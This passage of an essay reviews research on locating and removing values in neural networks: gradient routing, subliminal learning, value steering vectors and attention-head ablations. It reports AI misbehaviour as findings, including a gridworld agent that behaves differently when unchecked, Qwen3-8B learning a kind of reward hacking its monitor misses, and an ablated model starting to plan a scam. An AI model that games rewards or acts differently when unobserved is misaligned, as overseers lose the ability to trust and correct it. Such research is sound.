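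In a 254-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, this method removed more biology knowledge than leaving the biology articles out of the training data, at the same level of general ability. It used about 6% more computation. An attacker had to train the model on 92 million tokens of biology to restore the knowledge, about as many as for a model that had never seen the articles. After a standard method that removes knowledge after training, 13 million tokens were enough. Shilov and colleagues also found that less knowledge leaked out of the reserved weights as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

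So a network can have a part that passes the removal test for a body of knowledge if someone labels enough of the relevant data before training. Data relevant to values would be harder to label than data about biology, for the same reason that goals are hard to probe for.

### Routing a tendency

Two experiments have applied routing to behavior. In the earlier one, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent on a 5 × 5 grid with two special squares, Diamond and Ghost, and wanted it to go only to Diamond. They could check only some of the time which square it had reached, and the agent could see whether a square was subject to checking. Under ordinary rewards, it learned to avoid Ghost when it would be caught and to go to a nearby Ghost when it wouldn't.

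With routing, the network had two expert modules and a gate that blended their outputs. Checked episodes that ended at Diamond trained one expert, and those that ended at Ghost trained the other. Unchecked episodes trained the whole network. After training, the researchers used only the Diamond expert. With 5% of squares subject to checking, it did about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

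The later experiment concerns reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in ways the developers didn't intend. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a monitor catches some kinds of cheating and always misses others. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, and cut its reward whenever the monitor flagged cheating. The model stopped the kind of cheating that the monitor caught but learned another kind, which it used on about 26% of its attempts.

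Their method freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons, called adapters, to every MLP. Flagged attempts update only the "forget" adapter, at double strength, while unflagged attempts update both. At the same time, the model trains on separate problems that offer no way to cheat, with the forget adapter switched off. The developers delete the forget adapter before releasing the model.

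Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it hardly cheated, even in ways the monitor could not catch, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than at the start on a version of the task that made cheating impossible. When the researchers trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts, so much of the reduction in cheating came from the routing.

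This result comes closer to a separable disposition than any other result on modularity, but the monitor had to define the tendency in advance, and the researchers chose where training would put it. The experiment gives no evidence that ordinary training would have gathered the same tendency in one place. Networks trained this way could still be used to test methods for finding dispositions, because the researchers know where the tendency is.

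Ward and colleagues report that routing often does worse on the intended task than cutting the reward does. Useful skills can end up in the forget adapter and be lost when it is removed, and a model that comes to cheat on every attempt has no honest attempts left to learn from. In two of six toy environments, performance on the intended task fell close to zero when the model did not practice with the forget adapter switched off.

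Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion weights, on recorded coding sessions, half of which contained cheating. When instructed to cheat on 99 new tasks, the routed version never did, while the original model and a version trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30%. They did only one training run per method, and they note that ignoring such an instruction isn't always desirable.

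Deleting the forget adapter can't explain this result by itself. The deletion leaves the original model plus the other adapter, and the original model cheated when told to. Whatever stopped the routed version from cheating must therefore lie in the adapter the researchers kept, or in how that adapter interacts with the original weights. The researchers didn't route the tendency not to cheat anywhere.

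## How much of a model's values comes from its architecture

A model's values could depend on its architecture, its initialisation (the random numbers that fill the weights before training), or its training data and rewards. Most experiments change more than one of these at once. Gradient routing gave networks with the same architecture different tendencies by changing how they learned. Experiments that change the architecture and keep the learning process fixed are much rarer.

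### Training one network to win or to lose

Steven Byrnes gives an example in which only the reward changes. AlphaZero learns the board game Go by playing against itself, and a reward for winning makes it superhumanly good. Reversing the reward before training would produce a program that is superhumanly good at losing. Both programs would have the same architecture and initial weights, so any difference in their aims would come from the reward.

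A commenter replied that reversing the reward's sign is an extreme change, and that brain-like systems might keep roughly the same values under milder ones. The commenter was disputing how sensitive values are to the reward, and didn't suggest that AlphaZero's architecture favours winning.

One supporter of shard theory expects a large enough transformer and a large enough convolutional network to learn similar values if they are trained on the same data in the same order. The prediction applies only if both networks have the same capabilities and receive the same reinforcement. The supporter illustrated these conditions by imagining a child with a dog's brain. A child with a dog's innate rewards for smells and tastes would come to value different foods, and a child with human rewards but a brain that couldn't learn to read would never come to value reading.

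Developers usually compute an AI system's reward outside the network, so they can give two architectures the same reward. Capabilities are harder to equalise. Suppose two models help users plan dinner, but one loses track of long conversations. Users reward either model for remembering an allergy mentioned at the start, but only the model that can keep track earns that reward, so only that model learns to look out for allergies. The architecture has then affected the models' values through their abilities. Shard theory allows for this, but doing so makes the claim hard to test, because a supporter could attribute any difference in values to some difference in ability.

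Chance can affect what a network learns to prefer even when the architecture and training procedure are the same. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to reach an object in a simplified maze, then tested whether they followed its colour or its shape. The agents had learned to detect the object through a single, arbitrary colour channel. Retraining with a different random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, could change the preference. A seed usually sets both the initial weights and the order of experience, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

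### Changing the data

For language models, the cleanest comparisons start from one pretrained model and vary the later training. That training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation, which uses pairs of better and worse responses, often follows.

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, fine-tuned four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on two public datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and responses. They asked each model 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the responses as supporting, neutral or opposing. They define a model's value on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance, which is narrower than a stable tendency across many situations.

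The same Llama model with three billion weights responded differently on immigration depending on its training data. Training on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral response by 0.38, while training on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive response by 0.15. These shifts matched the datasets, in which 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Qwen models moved in the same directions. Much of the change came early in training, and Llama's shift towards neutrality on WildChat took about 9% of the training steps.

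Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation on two standard datasets then changed these values little, although some of their results show larger changes, such as a 0.27 rise in support on climate change with one method. They attribute the generally small effect to the data, in which the better and worse responses differ mostly in style. When they built pairs of responses with opposite stances and marked the supportive one as better, the result depended on the algorithm. Support for immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO, which penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. So the same architecture, starting weights and data can still produce different values if the training algorithm differs.

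### Where Olmo gets its values

Olmo 3 7B is an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its training data and its weights at each stage. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, uses it to trace when values change during training. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a longer account of the work, describes the test. Each of its 43,960 queries sets two values against each other, drawn from a list of 265 that includes "luxury" and "trauma responsiveness". For every query, Claude 4 Opus wrote 14 sample responses, ranging from very opposed (0) to very favourable (6) towards each value. A language model then placed Olmo's response on the two scales, and the value with the higher score won.

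The researchers converted the wins into a score s for each value with a Bradley-Terry model, the kind of formula that ranks players from the results of their matches:

P(value i beats value j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Two values with equal scores each win half the time. If one value's score is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time.

Olmo's architecture stayed the same throughout training, but its ranking of safety-related values changed. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, ranked them low. Supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of how to handle harmful requests, raised their ranking. DPO then lowered it, so the final model doesn't give safety much priority. Reinforcement learning came last and changed little, perhaps because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

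Sun and colleagues also predicted how DPO would change a model's values without running it. For each pair of responses in the dataset, they subtracted the model's activations on the rejected response from its activations on the chosen one. They measured how far this difference pointed along a direction representing each value, then averaged over the dataset. The resulting ranking of values correlated with the ranking of actual changes, with a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

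Most of the change was a lower tendency to refuse requests, and Sun and colleagues think their method was probably detecting that. In the test, the response that most favours a value such as "intellectual property rights" is often a refusal. A model that refuses less scores lower on many values at once, so one underlying change can look like dozens. The researchers made a second test that avoids refusals, but changes in values on that test were still somewhat correlated with refusal.

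A dataset's effect also depends partly on the weights that process it. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a subset of the DPO data, the model became safer, and its values changed more than with the original labels. The pairs were identical, so the difference came from what the model had already learned. Fine-tuning on code with bugs lowered some safety-related values. The model's own activations predicted this moderately well, but a general-purpose measure of the text's meaning did not.

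### What pretraining leaves in place

To see more clearly how much the pretrained weights matter, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning data of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They studied cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate. Before the swap, the two models had opposite biases. On one measure of how far an argument's believability sways a judgement of its logic, the fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and the fine-tuned T5 scored 0.50.

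The researchers fine-tuned each model on both sets of instructions, with three random seeds for each combination, and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data. Random seeds added only a little variation. The researchers found the same result when they tested versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

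This doesn't show that architecture causes the biases, because OLMo and T5 also differ in initialisation and pretraining data, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the three. Cognitive biases are also not values, and other tendencies appear later in training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue made a model give up an answer it otherwise got right. In one line of models, the rate rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) found that Olmo's age bias in hiring decisions also worsened at that stage and hardly changed afterwards.

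### Changing the architecture

No published study appears to have trained two architectures on the same data and compared the values they learned, but several come close.

Merrill, Li and colleagues (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026) trained a counterpart to Olmo 3 7B in which three-quarters of the layers replace attention with a recurrent component, which carries a compressed summary from one token to the next. The two models had nearly the same training recipe and have 7.0 and 6.8 billion weights. The hybrid reached the same score on a general knowledge test with 49% fewer training tokens. On a test with long documents, it scored 85.0 against 70.9 for Olmo 3, though the hybrid also used a different method for handling long inputs.

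These comparisons of ability show that equal data doesn't guarantee equal capabilities, so the condition in shard theory's claim would fail for this pair. The researchers also applied Olmo 3's later training stages to the hybrid, so it is a natural candidate for the 43,960-query test. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) compared a transformer with a Mamba model, another recurrent design, after training both on the same synthetic moral tales in Romanian. It measured their grammar, prediction and speed, and the transformer predicted text slightly better.

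*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares how an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model represent moral concepts. Each layer of the mixture-of-experts model uses eight of its 64 small networks for each token. Both models came from the Allen Institute and had comparable training data. Six probes, for themes such as care, fairness and loyalty, gave directions that were related to one another in similar ways in both models. It took about 2.3 times less noise to make the probes fail in the mixture-of-experts model, mainly because its activations were smaller.

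Two somewhat different architectures can represent moral topics in similar ways. But the probes were trained on only 32 pairs of sentences per theme, and they detect what a text is about. A model could recognise betrayal in a story equally well whether it tended to discourage betrayal or recommend it.

### A preference that passes through numbers

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a dataset can teach one model a preference without teaching it to another model of similar ability. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls more often than before, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and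 student came from the same base model.

A toy network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows how a student can pick up its teacher's preference for owls by training on number prompts. The network's output on number prompts is w₁ + w₂, and its preference for owls is w₂. Both weights start at 0 in the teacher and the student. The teacher's w₂ is then raised to 1, so its output and its preference for owls are both 1. The student is trained only to match that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5). The student's preference for owls is now 0.5.

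Now suppose a second student comes from a different base model. Its output on number prompts is also w₁ + w₂, but its preference for owls is w₁ − w₂. It learns from the same numbers and also stops at (0.5, 0.5), but its preference for owls is still 0. Training on the numbers changes w₁ and w₂, but whether that change produces a preference for owls depends on the network's other weights.

The original study argued more generally that, under certain conditions, learning from a teacher's outputs moves a student with the same initial weights in the teacher's direction. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains the requirement similarly, saying that both models need the same internal structures linking a preference to small shifts in the numbers.

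"The same starting weights" can mean the random numbers before pretraining or the finished base model before fine-tuning. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, separated these two cases using families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo. They trained many students per condition and counted how many ended with a stronger preference than every control student. The control students had learned from numbers generated by a model without the trait. Few students would exceed all the controls by chance.

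| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same base model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same base model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initialisation, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
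| OLMo, different initialisation, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of the shared properties is necessary. It was far weaker whenever the base models differed, even when the only difference was the order of the pretraining data. In Pythia, sharing an initialisation helped more than sharing the data order, but in OLMo sharing the data helped slightly more. Pythia and OLMo differ in size, initialisation and data as well as architecture, so the last row doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required training the student for so long that this damaged its language skills.

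Transfer also depends on what the student is trained on. When a student learns from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, a preference for bears passes between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Those probabilities include ones for animal names, and Tang and colleagues found that removing these names greatly reduced the transfer. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) also cites evidence that ordinary text can carry a trait between architectures. Transfer seems to depend less on the student's weights when a trait is expressed in words than when it is hidden in numbers.

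It's unclear whether the students learn values at all. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The transfer was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so the effect isn't only a product of LoRA.

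The dependence on context is harder to dismiss. In one test by Nief and colleagues, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the standard introduction used in training. Without that introduction, it mentioned them in 12.9%, close to the 8.9% before training. A preference that depends on a particular introduction isn't much of a stable tendency. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) adds that most studies use teachers that favour the trait, so their results don't show whether the student has acquired the preference or only become more likely to mention the animal.

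With those reservations, the results suggest that a learned preference is stored as a change relative to one particular base model. Two models can have the same architecture and the same preference for owls, but the weight changes that produce it may have little in common. Isolating the change in one Pythia model and adding it to another would probably produce a much weaker preference, or none, even if the two base models differed only in the order of their training documents.

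## Attempts to locate human values in language models

Some researchers start from a finished chat model and a list of human values, then look for the parts of the network that correspond to each value. The parts they look for include directions in the residual stream, MLP neurons and attention heads. Most of these studies use open models with fewer than ten billion weights.

### Directions for ten values

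*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) takes its list of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who proposed ten basic values that occur across cultures. These include achievement, power, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to you) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

A model can express one of these values because training gave it that tendency or because the prompt told it to. Han and colleagues call the first intrinsic expression and the second prompted expression. Earlier studies had used one or the other. Su and colleagues (2025) looked for value neurons with a method called ValueLocate, which prompts a model to express particular values. Jin and colleagues (2025) derived vectors for steering a model's values without such prompts. Han and colleagues asked whether intrinsic and prompted expression use the same parts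 of the network.

They collected 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations and had each model answer under two conditions. In one, the model had no system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation). In the other, a system prompt told it to value, for example, excitement, novelty and challenge. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the responses by whether they expressed the value. On a sample of 300, its labels agreed with those of human annotators 91.5% of the time. The vector for a value is a difference of means:

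v = mean of a(r) over responses that express the value − mean of a(r) over responses that do not

Here a(r) is the residual stream at one layer, averaged over all tokens of response r. Han and colleagues computed a separate vector for each value, layer and condition.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two groups of responses have in common, such as being in English, but it leaves every difference between them. In the paper's example for achievement, the response that expresses the value is a reply to a question about getting a higher salary, and the one that doesn't is a reply to someone who wants to stop judging their self-worth by their productivity. If such pairs are typical, the vector also contains some of the difference between career advice and emotional support.

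### What the vectors do

The intrinsic and prompted vectors for a value pointed in partly similar directions at every layer. To see what each one did alone, Han and colleagues subtracted from each vector the part along the other. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (4, 3) and the prompted vector is (5, 0). The part of the intrinsic vector along the prompted one is (4, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 3).

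They then steered the models with each vector at every token and gave them Schwartz's questionnaire. Respondents read descriptions of people with different priorities and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. In a second version, the models wrote free-form answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10. The table gives the average change in score for Qwen2.5-7B across the ten values.

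| Vector added | Questionnaire, English | Questionnaire, five languages | Free-form, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without the prompted part | +0.23 | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without the intrinsic part | +1.31 | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The vectors all came from English responses but also shifted answers in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean, so they represent more than particular English words. When the part shared by the intrinsic and prompted vectors was removed, the intrinsic vector lost most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the prompted vector kept more than half. Han and colleagues conclude that the shared part is crucial for expressing values and that prompting adds something of its own. In the free-form test, however, each vector kept about half its effect without the shared part, so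 the difference between them depends partly on the test.

The extra component in the prompted vectors, compared with the intrinsic ones, seems to have little to do with any particular value. It was similar for all ten values, and adding it made models more likely to follow instructions in general, including some that conflicted with their safety training.

Han and colleagues chose the largest steering strength that lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than 5 points, so the small loss in ability was more a condition of the experiment than a finding. A model's writing can also get worse without lowering its MMLU score. With the complete prompted vector, 34% of the two-word sequences in the model's responses were distinct, compared with 20% with only the part unique to prompting.

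They also chose the layer and strength using the same questionnaire, which probably inflates the scores in the table. But the vectors also changed the model's answers to a separate set of dilemmas. The method was much less reliable in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. At a strength of 2, the intrinsic vector raised the English score by 0.80 and lowered the Korean score by 1.61. At a strength of 4, the English gain shrank to 0.23.

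### From directions to neurons

An MLP neuron always writes to the residual stream along the same line, so researchers can compare that line with a value vector. For each value, Han and colleagues projected neurons' output weights onto the plane containing the intrinsic and prompted vectors, then selected the 15% of neurons in a layer with the largest projections. They called a neuron shared if its projection pointed within 30 degrees of the main direction common to both vectors, and unique to one kind of expression if it pointed within 30 degrees of the axis that separates the two.

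Multiplying the output of the neurons shared by intrinsic and prompted value expression by 7 raised Qwen2.5-7B's English questionnaire score by 1.28. The same change raised the score by 0.66 when applied to the neurons unique to prompted expression, and by only 0.03 when applied to those unique to intrinsic expression. So the model's own way of expressing a value seems to depend mostly on neurons that prompting also uses.

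The researchers chose the 15% figure, so it doesn't show that values occupy a small part of the network. Amplifying these neurons, like other kinds of steering, doesn't show that the model's usual behaviour depends on them.

Han and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether a response expressed a value. The probes were very accurate, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 0.95. But in Qwen2.5-7B, steering along a probe's direction raised the intrinsic score by only 1.72, while steering at the same strength along the difference of means raised it by 2.41. The best direction for detecting a value is therefore not necessarily the best one for changing the model's behaviour.

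### Attention heads for six properties

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. It covers harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, though the last three are closer to style than to values.

In one study, researchers gave language models questions paired with good or bad answers and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head at the last token. For honesty, the probes learned to distinguish true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3% of heads had a probe with accuracy above 0.8 for harmlessness, honesty, helpfulness or coherence. Many more heads carried information about complexity and verbosity.

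To test whether the heads mattered, Ma and colleagues took the 15% with the most accurate probes for each property and multiplied their output by a factor close to zero. That is at least five times as many heads as passed the 0.8 mark in Qwen3-8B, so the test doesn't show that 3% of the heads can account for a value. For comparison, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Another language model judged whether each response had the property. The table shows the share of Llama 3.1 8B's responses that did.

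| Property | Intact model | Random heads off | Chosen heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (MaliciousInstruct) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Harmlessness (JailbreakBench) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

On MaliciousInstruct, removing the chosen heads lowered the harmlessness score by 0.26, while removing random heads lowered it by 0.20, an effect Ma and colleagues describe as marginal. Random removal therefore did about three-quarters as much damage as removing the chosen heads. The honesty result is much better evidence of localisation, because removing the chosen heads lowered that score by 0.47, compared with 0.20 for random heads.

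Because one random set of heads could be unrepresentative, they repeated the comparison with five. For honesty in Llama 3.1 8B, removing random heads gave an average score of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so the 0.14 from removing the chosen heads is well outside the usual range. Removing the chosen heads damaged honesty, helpfulness and coherence significantly more than random removal in all six models, but damaged harmlessness significantly more in only four. Yi-1.5-9B was slightly safer without its harmlessness heads (0.37) than without random ones (0.35).

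### What else the ablations damaged

A model that can no longer write properly may look less honest and less helpful without having lost either value. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-8B refused to design a lottery scam. After the researchers switched off its harmlessness heads, it began planning the scam but soon started repeating the same sentences, so it had also lost some of its ability to write.

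Ma and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by measuring how well the models predicted ordinary text. On each collection of text, every model they tested had the same perplexity whether it was intact, its value heads were off or random heads were off. Llama, for example, scored 10.14 on one collection and 18.36 on another in all three conditions. Switching off 15% of a network's heads should change its predictions at least slightly, so the ablation may not have been active during this test.

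The judges saw each answer without the question, which makes it hard to assess helpfulness. On a sample of 50 answers, they agreed closely with a human about harmlessness but only moderately about honesty.

The choice of labels also affected which heads the method found. The researchers first treated responses rated 4 for coherence as coherent and those rated 0 or 1 as incoherent. When they counted only responses rated 0 as incoherent, the new ranking of heads correlated only weakly with the old one (0.24). Switching off the newly chosen heads raised the coherence score from 0.79 to 0.85 instead of lowering it. The ranking for helpfulness was much more stable, with a correlation of 0.81.

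Steering the chosen heads had smaller effects than removing them. Adding each head's difference of means raised honesty from 0.62 to 0.69 in Yi-1.5-9B and from 0.61 to 0.64 in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers steered all six properties at once in Qwen3-8B, honesty rose from 0.68 to 0.70 on one dataset, but harmlessness fell from 0.66 to 0.60. These scores came from a sample of 200 questions per dataset, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a change of 2 or 3 points could easily be due to chance.

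### Values that share heads

Researchers call values entangled when changing or measuring one also affects another. Ma and colleagues found that switching off the attention heads for any one of harmlessness, honesty and helpfulness also affected the other two.

Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so the top 15% for any property is about 154 heads. The harmlessness and honesty sets have 95 heads in common, and the helpfulness set shares 86 with harmlessness and 89 with honesty. Two random sets of this size would share about 23. Ma and colleagues also argue mathematically that steering several values together can improve all of them, but they assume that different values' heads overlap very little, whereas here each pair of sets shares more than half its heads.

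The values could still be separate within a head, because a head writes to many dimensions. In the heads that harmlessness and honesty shared, their directions were 94 degrees apart on average, close to the right angle expected of unrelated directions. The directions for harmlessness and helpfulness were only 64 degrees apart. Even when two values have separate directions, switching off a whole head can damage both, just as deleting one of the dinner model's two neurons corrupted both meat and cost. Removing a single direction from each shared head would be a fairer test of whether honesty can be removed without removing harmlessness.

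### When moral judgement affects grammar

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) studied a different kind of overlap. People know that a good deed and a good sentence are good in different ways. Cho and colleagues suspected that language models would confuse the two, partly because we use the word "good" for both.

Researchers wrote 68 sentences in which moral goodness and grammatical correctness varied independently, including grammatical and ungrammatical versions of sentences about donating a kidney and selling fake cancer medicine. Human ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen rated the grammar of a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.77, and that of a sentence about using retirement savings to fund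 clean water at 9.29.

The researchers did the same with price, adding an object of known value to each scene, such as a $25 or a $7,500 watch on a nurse's wrist. When Qwen rated the objects alone, its ratings correlated with their prices at 0.78. In the moral scenes, that correlation fell to 0.24, while the correlation between its ratings and how moral the action was reached 0.73.

Moral content distorted the ratings of grammar and price, but grammar and price hardly affected the moral ratings. In both GPT-3.5 and Qwen, the moral ratings correlated with human ones at 0.97. Newer closed models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0, distinguished morality from grammar about as well as people did, so the same confusion may not occur in current systems.

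Cho and colleagues then looked for the cause in the activations of three open models. They derived directions for moral, grammatical and economic goodness from pairs of contrasting sentences and removed one direction d from the activations h:

h′ = h − α(d · h)d

Setting α = 1 deletes the component along d, and α = 2 reverses its sign, so a moral component of 3 becomes 0 or −3. Removing the moral direction from Qwen's middle layers reduced the correlation between its ratings and human ratings on a separate set of moral scenarios from 0.92 to 0.68. But Qwen's grammar ratings improved, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer.

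Removing the grammatical direction made the grammar ratings worse and improved the moral ratings at some layers. Together with the effect of removing the moral direction, this is close to a double dissociation between grammatical and moral judgement, even though their representations interfere in the intact model. Removing the economic direction had no consistent effect, perhaps because the price ratings were already poor.

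The overlap also appeared in the activations of base models, which haven't yet been trained to respond to users. Later training changed its size in two of the three models. Cho and colleagues suggest that such overlap might help explain emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly more broadly, but they haven't tested this.

### An axis for expected success

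In reinforcement learning, "value" means the reward an agent can expect from its current state onwards. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (*The Value Axis*, 2026) looked for something like this in Qwen3-8B. Their axis measures whether the model appears to be on course to succeed at whatever it is trying to do.

Researchers used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant revises paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives a score of +1 or −1 for success or failure. They took the first paragraph after the assistant worked out the rule and subtracted the average activations before the rule was satisfied from the average activations afterwards. The resulting direction distinguished the two parts of the paragraph for 25 new rules, with an AUROC above 0.95.

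The direction also carried over to other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, activations along the direction were higher when the model believed its answer was correct, and they dropped just before the model changed its approach. Steering towards high value made the model less likely to reconsider and led it to write code with fewer comments. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects.

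A model helping a burglar and a model refusing to help could both score high on this axis if each was succeeding at its task. In LeCun's proposed agent, the axis would correspond more closely to the critic's predictions than to the hard-wired cost.

Preference training did affect values on the axis, however. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 copies of the model to pick a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit". The favoured word had the highest value in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The copies also wrote fewer comments in their code when they had to use their favoured word in variable names, as though using it made them more confident about an unrelated task.

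But raising the value of an option in the user's list didn't make the model pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable an option is. Editing the axis would change how readily the model persists without changing its goal.

### Representing a value and holding it

A model trained on human writing has to represent ambition, kindness and cruelty to predict what people will write about them, but it need not have these traits, just as a novelist can create a convincing greedy character without being greedy. If adding a direction to a model's activations makes it talk as if it wanted power, this shows that the model can express a desire for power, but not that it tends to seek power when nobody steers it.

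Several of Han and colleagues' results fit this weaker reading. Their vectors worked for all ten of Schwartz's values, including some that his theory treats as opposed, such as benevolence and achievement. Steering also had the smallest effect on values that a model already expressed strongly. The correlation between a model's initial score and the change from steering was −0.66 for the intrinsic vectors and −0.74 for the prompted ones. Han and colleagues attribute this to high scores having little room to rise. Whether or not they are right, the size of a steering effect does not measure how strongly the model holds a value.

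The shared directions for the ten values also formed roughly the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts, with related values close together and opposed values on opposite sides. This suggests that the directions capture how people understand the values to be related. But a model could learn those relations from text without holding any of the values, just as a historian can understand how the beliefs of an extinct religion fit together without sharing them.

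The intrinsic vectors come from responses that the model gave without being told what to value, so they are somewhat closer to its own tendencies. But almost any helpful assistant will give ambitious advice to a person who asks how to earn more money. Such a response expresses achievement because the question invites it, so a vector that contrasts it with other responses may capture the question's topic. The model would show a standing preference for achievement if it steered users towards ambition unprompted, or favoured achievement when it conflicted with another value.

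Ma and colleagues also ran their probes on texts they supplied, so the probes detect properties that the model recognises. Their ablations are better evidence about what the model does, because removing the chosen heads changed its own responses. For honesty, the change was much larger than the change from removing random heads.

It's less clear that they removed honesty. When asked what happens to an earthworm cut in half, Yi-1.5-9B first answered that each half would probably survive. After the researchers steered its honesty heads, it answered that the far half would eventually die. Nothing in the example suggests that the model knew this at first and concealed it. The heads may help the model retrieve facts or resist popular myths, in which case removing them would lead to more false answers without making the model more willing to deceive. A test of honesty as a value would need questions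 that the model has been shown to answer correctly, and some reason for it to answer them falsely.

Cho and colleagues' moral direction has a similar limitation. It affects how a model rates actions, but good moral judgement isn't evidence of moral motivation, as in the case of Byrnes's sociopaths.

Suppose two versions of the dinner model both have a direction for meatless food, but only one tends to recommend meatless meals. A probe would find the direction in both, and steering along it would make both recommend lentils. If both models accurately describe a vegetarian menu when asked, a difference of means could even produce the same vector for each. To find the tendency, a researcher would have to measure how active the direction is during ordinary requests that don't mention meat, without steering. The activation might be 0.2 in the model without the tendency and 3 in the model with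 it.

Even that could reflect a belief, because the second model might assume that its users are vegetarians. The researcher could check this as in the garden shed example, by telling both models that the user eats everything. If the second model's activity along the direction stays near 3 and it keeps recommending lentils, the direction is probably part of how a preference operates. The preference itself would also depend on the weights that turn an ordinary request for dinner into activity along that direction, and those weights may be in quite different parts of the network from the direction the probe found.

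## Whether a located disposition can be removed from the weights

Deleting a direction from a model's activations changes its behaviour only while the deletion is running, because the weights stay the same. To remove a disposition permanently, engineers have to change the weights, and knowing which direction in the activations carries it doesn't tell them which weights to change.

The most closely studied test case is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Researchers can produce it deliberately and keep the earlier version of the model, so they know which round of training caused it.

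### Bad lessons that spread

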